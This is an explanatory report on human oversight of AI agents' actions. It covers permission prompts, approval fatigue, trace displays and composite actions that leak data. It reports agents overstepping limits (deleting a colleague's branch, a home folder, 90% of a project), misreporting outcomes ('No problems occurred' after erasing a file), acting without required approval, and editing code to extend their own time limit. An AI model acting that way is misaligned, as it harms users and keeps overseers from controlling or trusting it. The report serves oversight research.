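# How well people can judge the low-level actions of AI agents, and how the possible damage of an action is assessed before it runs

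## What a person sees when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a user's goal by taking actions on a computer through tools. Coding agents edit files and run programs. Computer-use agents operate a browser or desktop with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Both kinds carry out a task through low-level actions. A low-level action is one operation as the machine receives it, such as a shell command, a file write, a click, or a call to another program's interface (an API call). Most of these actions are harmless, but a few delete data, spend money or send something confidential to a stranger, and the people responsible for the agent have to catch them. Whether they succeed depends on what they see of an action, when they see it, and whether anyone can work out beforehand what it might damage.

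### From a request to a command

The model inside an agent cannot run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract between the model and the software around it. The developer lists the available operations and the inputs each one takes. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a structured request with a name and arguments. The software runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then either makes another call or writes its final answer. A long coding task repeats this cycle many times. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the tool is `get_weather`, the argument is "San Francisco, CA", and the result is 15 degrees Celsius with some cloud.

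The most important tool for coding agents is the terminal, the text window through which programmers control a machine. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers. The terminal carries text in and out, a shell interprets the commands, and a harness connects the model to both, controls what the model sees and enforces the rules on what it may do. The paper also stresses that commands change persistent state. A deleted file stays deleted after the command ends, and every later command starts from that changed state.

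Some kinds of action are easier to inspect than others. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe API calls as the most legible interface an agent has, because the operation and its arguments have names and the service can check them before it acts. A click is much harder to inspect because its meaning depends on the window layout, the timing and what has focus, so a log entry with two screen coordinates is nearly useless without the screenshot. Shell commands probably fall in between, because their text is exact but can start any program on the machine.

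The developer's software can hold a tool call and show it to a person before running it. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished by the time the developer's software receives the record of the call.

### Before, during and after

A person can look at an agent's work at three points. Before the agent starts, the person may see a plan that describes the intended steps. While the agent works, the person may get permission prompts to allow or refuse individual actions before they run. Afterwards, the person can read the trace, which records the agent's actions, its comments and the results it received.

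Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, offers all of these in one interface. It lets the user edit the plan before the run, asks for approval before actions it treats as irreversible, and lists each action under a collapsible summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system with users, and uses the word "trace" to cover the displayed plan as well. The problem with the whole approach, according to the paper, is that steps listed in enough detail to expose errors are overwhelming to read, while a summary of the process can hide errors in its execution.

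What a person needs to know changes as an agent works. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, orders these questions in time, from what the agent is about to do, through what it is doing now, to whether it reached the goal and what side effects it had along the way. People would want to know about the side effects first, but they tend to find out only at the end.

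People who work in software rely heavily on reviewing an agent's work afterwards. In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.9% of respondents manually reviewed the agent's changes, 67.0% checked its reasoning trace or logs, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check. There is some evidence that this is too late for some errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent with one that split its work into steps the user could inspect and change, and reported that users caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. The study had only sixteen participants, too few to support the paper's broader conclusion that oversight needs participation instead of better review afterwards.

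### One deletion, four descriptions

A repository is a project's folder together with its saved history. Most programming teams manage their repositories with Git, which lets them keep several lines of work, called branches, in the same repository. A team might have one branch for a new login page and another for a bug fix. Technically, a branch is only a label that points to the latest saved version of a line of work.

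Each programmer has a full copy of the repository on their own computer, and the team normally keeps another on a server, which Git calls a remote. Local branches are on one person's machine, and remote branches are on the server, where colleagues rely on them. *Version Control with Git* (Loeliger, 2009) explains that deleting a local branch removes it only from that machine, unless the user separately asks to delete it from the remote too.

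Programmers, too, can confuse a branch on the server with their local record of it. Each local copy also holds notes of where the server's branches stood at the last contact, which *Remote Branches*, a chapter of Git's online manual, likens to bookmarks. In 2012 a user wrote to Git's mailing list, puzzled that he had deleted a remote branch with `git branch -r -d` and it had vanished from his list, yet the server still had it. Running `git push origin :<branch>` did delete it from the server, although this form of the command indicates deletion only by a colon. Hamano (2012), in *Deletion of remote branches*, replied that both commands were working as designed, since the first removes the local copy and the second removes the authoritative version.

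In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described several incidents adapted from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a delete. Only the request in the table below comes from that account. The other rows are a reconstruction, with the command in the form given in Git's manual.

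| Level of description | What the person would read |
|---|---|
| Request | "clean up old branches" |
| Plan step | Find stale branches and delete them |
| Command | `git push origin --delete login-fix report-v2 payments` |
| Effect | Three branches are gone from the team's server, and `payments` held a week of a colleague's unfinished work |

The request doesn't name specific branches. "Old" could mean merged into the main project, untouched for months, or no longer of interest to the user. The request also doesn't specify whose branches to include, and Anthropic points out that the user may have meant only the local ones. The user presumably knew which branches they meant, but the agent had to guess.

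The plan step looks more definite, but it leaves out the arguments (the server, the names and the pattern). A user who approves the step also approves whatever pattern the agent later chooses. Adding "on the server" to the plan might have been enough to make the user object.

The command removes the ambiguity about targets by giving three names and one operation, but it doesn't show the state of the system it will act on. Even `origin` is only Git's default nickname for the server a copy came from, so the same line typed in a different folder can reach a different server. Nothing in the line shows who works on `payments` or whether its contents exist anywhere else, and the agent may not know either. If it drew up its list from the local bookmarks, the list was as old as the last contact with the server, and a colleague could have added work since. Git-Mastery's *Lessons*, a tutorial, notes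 that a user can delete a remote branch without ever having opened it, as long as they know its name. Anthropic classes this kind of error as an "honest mistake", in which the agent misjudges the blast radius (everything the action could change or damage), for instance by assuming that a branch is its own when it isn't.

An effect is the difference an action makes to files, data, accounts or services. Here, a person can see the effect only after the branches are gone, and even then they see little of it. Git confirms each deletion with a line that contains the word "deleted" and the branch's name, but nothing about the work that was on it. Colleagues may not notice for a while because, as Tower's *Deleting Branches* explains, the branch can stay in their own lists until they tell Git to clear out dead entries. This also happens outside Git. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents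 decide to use tools, includes actions whose consequences show only after execution among the failures that are hard to diagnose in time.

Anthropic calls the deletion irreversible, while according to Git's manual the command removes a pointer, the server generally keeps the data until a periodic clean-up, and recovery is often easy. Both can be right, because whether the team can get the work back depends on facts about the server and other people's machines that the command doesn't show. The colleague can push `payments` back in seconds if she still has it on her laptop, but the work is lost if she has replaced the laptop and nobody notices the deletion until after the clean-up. Treating the deletion as irreversible is the sensible default for anyone who cannot check.

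Longer tasks make this worse. Zhu and Cai note that a call can have valid arguments and still be the wrong call, and that a series of permitted calls can add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted. For example, a person might approve forty commands one at a time, each deleting a stale branch as routine cleanup, when they would not have approved deleting all forty at once.

### How legibility became a demand

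Legibility is how well a person who is shown an action can tell what it will change. The term entered AI governance in December 2023 with OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, including "Legibility of Agent Activity". They reasoned that the more users know about an agent's actions and internal reasoning, the more easily they can notice that something has gone wrong and step in.

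They had two kinds of display in mind. One was the model's written reasoning, which they were already wary of because early research had found that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down. The other was a ledger of actions taken, which slows the agent down less than approvals do. They added that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

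In discussing the practice of requiring approval, Shavit and colleagues ask how the company that deploys an agent can make sure the user has enough context to understand the implications of what they approve. This is the harder problem, and they list it among their open questions. In their cautionary example, a user asks for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

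The later paper *Visibility into AI Agents* considers what people other than the user need to know, and assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to hold the responsible parties to account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists legibility, meaning that people can understand an agent's actions, as its ninth principle, and distinguishes it from auditability, which means that people can reconstruct those actions. It therefore calls on developers to provide more than an opaque log of actions, and on deployers to choose which consequential decisions the system flags to users as they happen.

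These governance texts put much of their emphasis on the agent's plan, choice of tools and reasoning. This information is useful, but a person can understand all of it without knowing what an action will change. The user in the branch case could have followed the agent's reasoning (old branches are clutter, these look old, so delete them) without knowing about the colleague's week of work.

### Noticing, understanding, anticipating

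Research on pilots, anaesthetists and other operators of complex systems offers a standard for what an overseer needs. In 1995 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published a model of situation awareness with three levels: noticing the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. Someone overseeing the branch deletion would have to notice that a delete command is waiting, understand that it acts on the team's server, and anticipate that unfinished work will be lost.

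The model comes with *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*. The version reproduced in a study of 200 critical incidents in anaesthesia and intensive care includes data that was not available, failure to monitor, a wrong or incomplete mental model, over-reliance on default values, and over-projection of current trends. All of these errors carry over fairly directly to judging an agent's actions. A prompt that displays only the command does not show the state of the server, so that data is not available. The puzzled Git user of 2012 had a wrong mental model of what his command touched. Someone who approves a deletion because the last ten went fine is over-projecting a trend.

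A person may notice an action and understand what operation it is without being able to foresee its result, so the two abilities need to be considered separately. An experienced programmer can read `git push origin --delete payments` in about a second but can't know what was on the branch without checking the server. *Let the Agent Do It?* found the same gap among practitioners. Most of them reviewed what their agents did, yet 62.6% of survey respondents expressed doubt about the actions their agents claimed to be taking, and one interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they had expected.

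Conversely, a project manager who has never used Git cannot read the command, but she could probably make the right decision if she saw a list of the three branches with the author of each, the date of its last change and a note that one of them exists nowhere else. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which proposes a graphical interface for overseeing coding agents, similarly argues that oversight depends less on showing people more information than on showing them the relevant information at the right time. For the branch deletion, that means getting the information from the server and showing it before the command runs.

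## How well people judge a single command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August post about the company's coding agent, reports a direct test of whether people stop a harmful command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

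The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's action reviewer, an automated system that allows or blocks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, while the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

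| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, people added almost nothing as a second check. A person checking after the software reviewer would have caught only six more commands, though six is a small number to draw conclusions from. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and about 5% of those it let through, so commands that were hard for the software to judge were probably hard for people too.

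The testers also did worse later in sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Security researchers call this approval fatigue, a decline in attention as a person answers more permission prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report the size of these groups or whether the timing was random. People who get through 50 prompts in a session may click through them quickly from the start.

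### Limits of the study

Anthropic sells the reviewer and published these numbers in the post explaining why the reviewer is becoming the default, so a replication would be useful. However, small choices in the study's design can't explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a folder. Some may also have assumed that the organisers of a paid study would not let anything bad happen. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

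A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands each side blocked. A fair comparison needs that figure, because a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% on this test and be useless. The closest figure in the post comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were right.

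Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, turned up in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. This is consistent with the experiment, but the users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

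Finally, every tester saw a raw command, and no group saw the same command with a sentence about what it would delete or where it would send data. The 13.6% therefore applies only to raw commands and doesn't show how much a better prompt would help.

### Three ways to miss a dangerous command

People were approving software requests they didn't understand long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied whether Android users paid attention to the list of permissions the system then showed when they installed an app, and whether they understood it. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the 2026 study of software practitioners, cites their work as evidence that both attention and understanding were limited.

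A person approving an agent's command may also not read the prompt, or may read it without understanding what the command does. Agents add a further difficulty, seen in the branch deletion, because a person can understand a command and still not know its result. An Android permission covered a fixed resource, such as the contact list or the camera. An agent chooses its commands as it works, so the person has to judge what each command will do in the current situation and whether it is relevant to the task.

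Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If people don't read prompts, the remedy is to show fewer of them, and if they read a prompt without understanding it, a plain description of the command would help. Neither helps much when the result depends on hidden facts, which someone or something then has to look up.

Anthropic's experiment only partly separates these failures. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention lapsed, since a command is no harder to understand at the sixtieth prompt than at the fifth. But even early in a session, about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command, and the published results don't show whether they skipped it or read it and saw nothing wrong. Recording how long each prompt stayed on the screen would have helped, as would asking the testers afterwards what the command did.

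Hidden facts probably mattered little, because the researchers chose visibly dangerous commands and the reviewer recognised most of them. In that respect the test was easier than real life, where a harmful command may look like any other. Some testers may also have recognised the danger and approved anyway because the machine wasn't theirs.

### Why people stop reading

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites 93% for the same product. Either number alone proves little, because most prompts are for routine commands and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic accepts this but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that users are approving prompts by reflex. It points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

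*Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 developers and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

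In the survey, 47.7% said they read carefully, yet only 13.6% of the other group caught a clearly dangerous command. Some of the gap could be because the two groups are different people doing different work. The rest must come from people overrating their own care or from careful reading that doesn't lead to the right answer, and both seem likely. In the same survey, 73.0% claimed to fully understand what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

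About three quarters of practitioners (76.6%) check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to cope with too many prompts, but it only works if the person can tell from the text that a command writes or deletes. Almost everyone (98.1%) was also more willing to permit actions that only read, but an agent can read a password from a file and then leak it.

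Developers who carefully review the code their agents write are not much more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the proportion ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

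Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so the difference probably isn't just due to heavy users hearing more stories and getting more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and it can't show causation. But it doesn't support the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read the prompts.

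Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This might only be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

### Rules that make the prompts go away

Many users find ways to avoid the prompts. The least drastic is to write an allow-rule, which approves in advance every command that matches a pattern. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

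Some of these rules are narrow, but many are broad. Anthropic puts the share that allow any shell command outright at 5%, and the share with rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in a language such as Python, at another 43%. A rule written `Bash(python:*)` approves every command that starts with `python`. Because a Python program can delete files, contact other machines and start any other shell command, the rule allows nearly everything. The people who wrote these rules may well not have known that, since the rule looks like permission to run Python programs, which is a normal part of the work.

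A bypass mode, which users call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), switches the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode, and 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A single coding task can produce dozens of approval prompts, and a person who answers each one properly has little time left for anything else, so laziness alone doesn't explain why people switch off these protections. But they sometimes forget to switch them back on. In one case from 2026 research on damaged files, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

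### Commands that are hard to decode

That case comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 13 products. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of software flaws. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

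Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and the other 83 described a weakness. The researchers also recorded the kind of damage in the 207 incidents and attacks. Agents overwrote files or wrote to them wrongly in 44% of these cases, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached outside the project folder in 42%. Where the outcome was known, at least some data was permanently lost in 40% of cases.

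Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to all 290 reports, often more than one each. The model contributed to 168, the software around it to 218, and the user's review to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions run without approval, and in 31, prompts didn't give the user enough information to decide.

These counts can't be used as rates because nobody knows how many sessions went well for each one that led to a report. Users who approved a disastrous command without reading it also have little reason to say so in public. An AI agent did much of the labelling, although the researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and reviewed its output. The collection does provide real cases, some of which show how much a command's meaning can depend on a character or two.

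One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, a tilde is shorthand for the user's home folder, which holds nearly all of their files on that machine. The agent didn't mark the tilde as an ordinary character, so the command deleted the home folder. The researchers rightly class this as the model's mistake, but a user who knew about the oddly named file could have read a command like `rm -r ~` and approved it, because it appeared to delete that file.

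Length is the more common obstacle. In an example from the paper, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo` in the folder above the current one. Codex responds with a prompt to approve a one-line script. Taken apart, the script has these pieces:

- `set -e` makes the shell stop as soon as a later step fails.
- `if [ ! -f ../foo ]` checks whether the file is missing. The two dots stand for the folder above.
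- `echo "ERROR: ../foo does not exist" >&2; exit 1` runs only if the file is missing. It prints an error message and quits.
- `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` makes the change. The program `sed` edits text, and the part in quotes swaps every "hello" for "replaced".
- `rg -n "replaced|hello" ../foo` searches the file for both words and prints the lines it finds, so that the agent can check the edit.
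- `|| true` makes the script count as a success even if that search finds nothing.

The whole command changes one word in one file. Only the `sed` part makes the change, and the rest is precaution and checking. A programmer can work this out in perhaps half a minute, which is a long time to spend on a one-word edit when the next prompt is about to arrive. Someone in a hurry may first notice "ERROR" and "exit", which don't matter here.

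The two characters `-i` are easy to miss, but they matter most because they make `sed` overwrite the file instead of printing the edited text on the screen. A reader who doesn't know this can understand the rest of the command and still not know whether it changes the file.

The same prompt includes an option to approve the command and stop asking about `sed -i`. The user has been thinking about one word in one file, but that option also covers later edits, presumably in files the user hasn't thought about. A hard-to-read prompt can lead to a broad allow-rule because accepting the option is the quickest way to avoid decoding the next prompt.

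### Readable commands with hidden results

Other commands are short and clear but still impossible to judge from their text alone. One of the 290 reports concerns a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command runs a script with a conventional name for a file that installs software, and people run such scripts all the time. But approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The prompt would look the same if someone had added a line to the script that copies the user's passwords to another machine.

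Zhong and colleagues give a similar example with `cargo build`, the standard command for building a program in the language Rust. If the project depends on a package that an attacker has tampered with, the package can run a script during the build that reads the user's key for logging in to other computers and changes the user's shell settings. The user has approved an ordinary build command and cannot see any of this from the prompt.

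More skill at reading commands would not have helped in either case. The user could read the script and any code it calls, but that may take longer than doing the task by hand. Asking the agent is unreliable, because it often can't tell what the script will do either. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after it had erased a file, and in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

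Software that filters commands by their text has the same problem. Most coding agents come with filters that allow or block commands matching certain patterns, and such filters failed in 52 of the reports because they checked a command's wording instead of its effect. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop Python code from deleting them. A person reviewing a raw command sees the same text as the filter. They may know more about the project, but that helps only if the command gives some hint of which part of the project it will affect.

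### What products put in the prompt

How well people make these decisions depends on what the prompt shows, which varies a good deal between products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. The first two columns below are based on their survey, and the last adds what each display leaves the user to work out.

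| What the prompt displays | Examples | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question, such as whether to allow the action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | Almost everything |
| The raw command | Claude Code | What the command does, and what it will change here |
| The action with a note about its risk | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider permissions | Whether the general risk applies to this case |
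| A diff of the file | Claude Code for file edits, Devin for finished code | Whether the change is a good one |
| An abstract plan | Devin | Which commands will carry it out |
| A summary that opens to show detail | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Whether the detail is worth opening |

Wang and colleagues found that products show diffs for file edits and plans for whole tasks, but the prompts people see most, those for single commands, usually contain only one line of raw text. Diffs are easy to produce because the software has the old and new contents of a file before it makes the edit. It has no list of a shell command's changes until the command has run. Zhong and colleagues propose a filesystem that lets the command run first and holds back its changes until the user has seen them.

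Sometimes users can't tell which actions will lead to a prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action covered by a permission setting, and users couldn't turn this off. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

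Michael and Roesner found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with the tool set to "Needs approval". A technical log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is fairly harmless, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that nothing has happened if no prompt appears. The researchers found no way to turn this behaviour off except by cutting off access to the tool.

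### When the prompt describes the action

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on how well people judge actions when they don't have to read commands. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action after seeing a prompt that described it. For another group, a model reviewed the actions. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

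The rules protected people less well than the other two designs, although Yan had expected them to do better. The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who judged each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't isolate the reason.

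From the published numbers, the rule-writers blocked about 40% of the overreach, which puts the people who judged every action at about 60%. Those people couldn't have read a shell command, yet their rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. They also did slightly better than the automated review, though the difference is too small to rely on.

The descriptions are only one possible reason for the difference. These participants answered 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, so refusing would have felt normal, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad command among routine ones. The participants had also judged two examples of each kind of consequence beforehand, which showed them what to look for. And spotting an unrequested purchase is a different task from spotting a command that wipes a disk. A study that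 gave programmers the same dangerous commands with and without a plain description would show how much of the difference comes from the description. Missing descriptions can't be the whole problem, since participants still let through about four in ten of the overreaching actions when they had a description of each one and had answered at most 17 prompts before it.

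## How well people follow a long sequence of actions

In the experiments described so far, people judged actions one at a time. An agent working on a real task may take dozens or hundreds of actions, and a person who judged each one correctly could still miss their combined effect.

### Four permitted steps

Suppose an online shop lets an agent do three things without asking: read the orders database, write files in the project folder, and publish the `docs` folder to the shop's public help site. Each permission is sensible, since the agent can't answer questions about orders without reading them, and staff publish the help pages several times a day. Someone asks the agent to add a realistic example to the help page about refunds, and it makes four calls.

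| Call | Why the rules allow it | The situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `query_orders(status="refunded", limit=20)` | The agent may read orders | The agent has 20 customers' names and addresses |
| `write_file("docs/refunds.csv", rows)` | The agent may write in the project folder | A file in the project contains those names and addresses |
| `edit_file("docs/refunds.md", new_text)` | The agent may write in the project folder | The help page links to the file |
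| `publish("docs")` | The agent may publish this folder | Anyone on the internet can download the file |

The shop would never have allowed an agent to publish customers' addresses, yet the agent broke none of its rules.

A person approving the calls one by one would also struggle. The first call looks like research. In the second, `rows` stands for whatever the first call returned, so the call doesn't show what will go into the file. Nobody could have checked the rows before the run, because the agent fetched them while it was running. The last call is identical to the one staff use every day, and was harmless an hour earlier, before the agent wrote a file that made it harmful.

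A reviewer has the best chance of catching the mistake at the second call, but only if they know that the rows describe real customers and that everything in `docs` ends up on the website. In a real session, forty unrelated calls might separate those two facts. If the agent had stopped after the third call, the next employee to publish the help pages would have released the addresses, and would have had no reason to look at an agent's trace first.

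Zhu and Cai call this a composition problem, as opposed to one of parsing a single call. They recommend keeping three decisions separate: the model proposes an action, the software around it applies a policy, and the service that receives the call gives the final authorisation. This is good practice, but it wouldn't have helped the shop if each decision were based only on the current call. The shop would need a rule against publishing any folder that contains customer data, and the software applying the rule would have to track where the file's contents came from.

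An agent can also change the conditions for its own later actions. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from tests of the AI Scientist. Sakana AI introduced this system for automating research in 2024. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If the edit had succeeded, someone who saw a later experiment finish on time would have needed to know that the limit had changed.

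Small errors accumulate too. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Zhu and Cai apply the same calculation to repeated runs of a whole task and conclude that a persuasive transcript is weaker evidence than a check of the final state over several runs.

Finding an agent's errors by reading its log takes more attention than most people have. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates four others that write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. The researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read. A person could probably look up the answer faster.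 Even the full log may not show why an agent chose a tool or changed its approach, because the records of a run are scattered across plans, tool calls and memory.

### What people miss in a full trace

In three studies of Magentic-UI, reported in February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

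The first test used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, because people tend to do other things while they wait for slow agents. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetisers wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of twelve.

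The one failed pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log contained no sign of the error, so to catch it the participant needed to compare the log with the cart itself or with a record that didn't come from the agent.

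In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust the agent anyway. Several others looked at the trace only if something in the final answer seemed wrong. That saves time, but it can miss prices the agent has estimated, because they look the same as real ones.

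These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the person's, so they don't measure how often people notice the agent's mistakes. To measure that, the researchers next gave people finished tasks and asked whether the answers were right.

### Shorter displays of the same work

Participants had complained that the full trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A cited explanation gave the answer in prose, with links to screenshots as evidence. The third display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one completed, and then the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests. The full trace was always available alongside these displays.

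Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged three answers with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Cited explanation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because a box labelled "read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read all of them or only the first.

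The list of assumptions probably helped because it showed what the agent had left open. A record of actions leaves out the sources the agent never opened and the information it failed to find. One participant valued the list because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find, whereas the other two displays conveyed unjustified confidence.

The ranking of the displays is only suggestive. The error rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display was also tested on different tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People using the list of requirements took over two minutes longer on average and consulted the full trace more often, which could explain part of their better result. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct answer.

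Participants ranked the full Magentic-UI display last of the four options for overall preference, but first for how well it would support checking an answer. People seem to know they need the detail even though they dislike reading it.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

In the final study, the researchers tested a display meant to give people the detail of the full trace without making them read all of it. The display showed the list of requirements and assumptions next to the trace and linked each item to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks across participants, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

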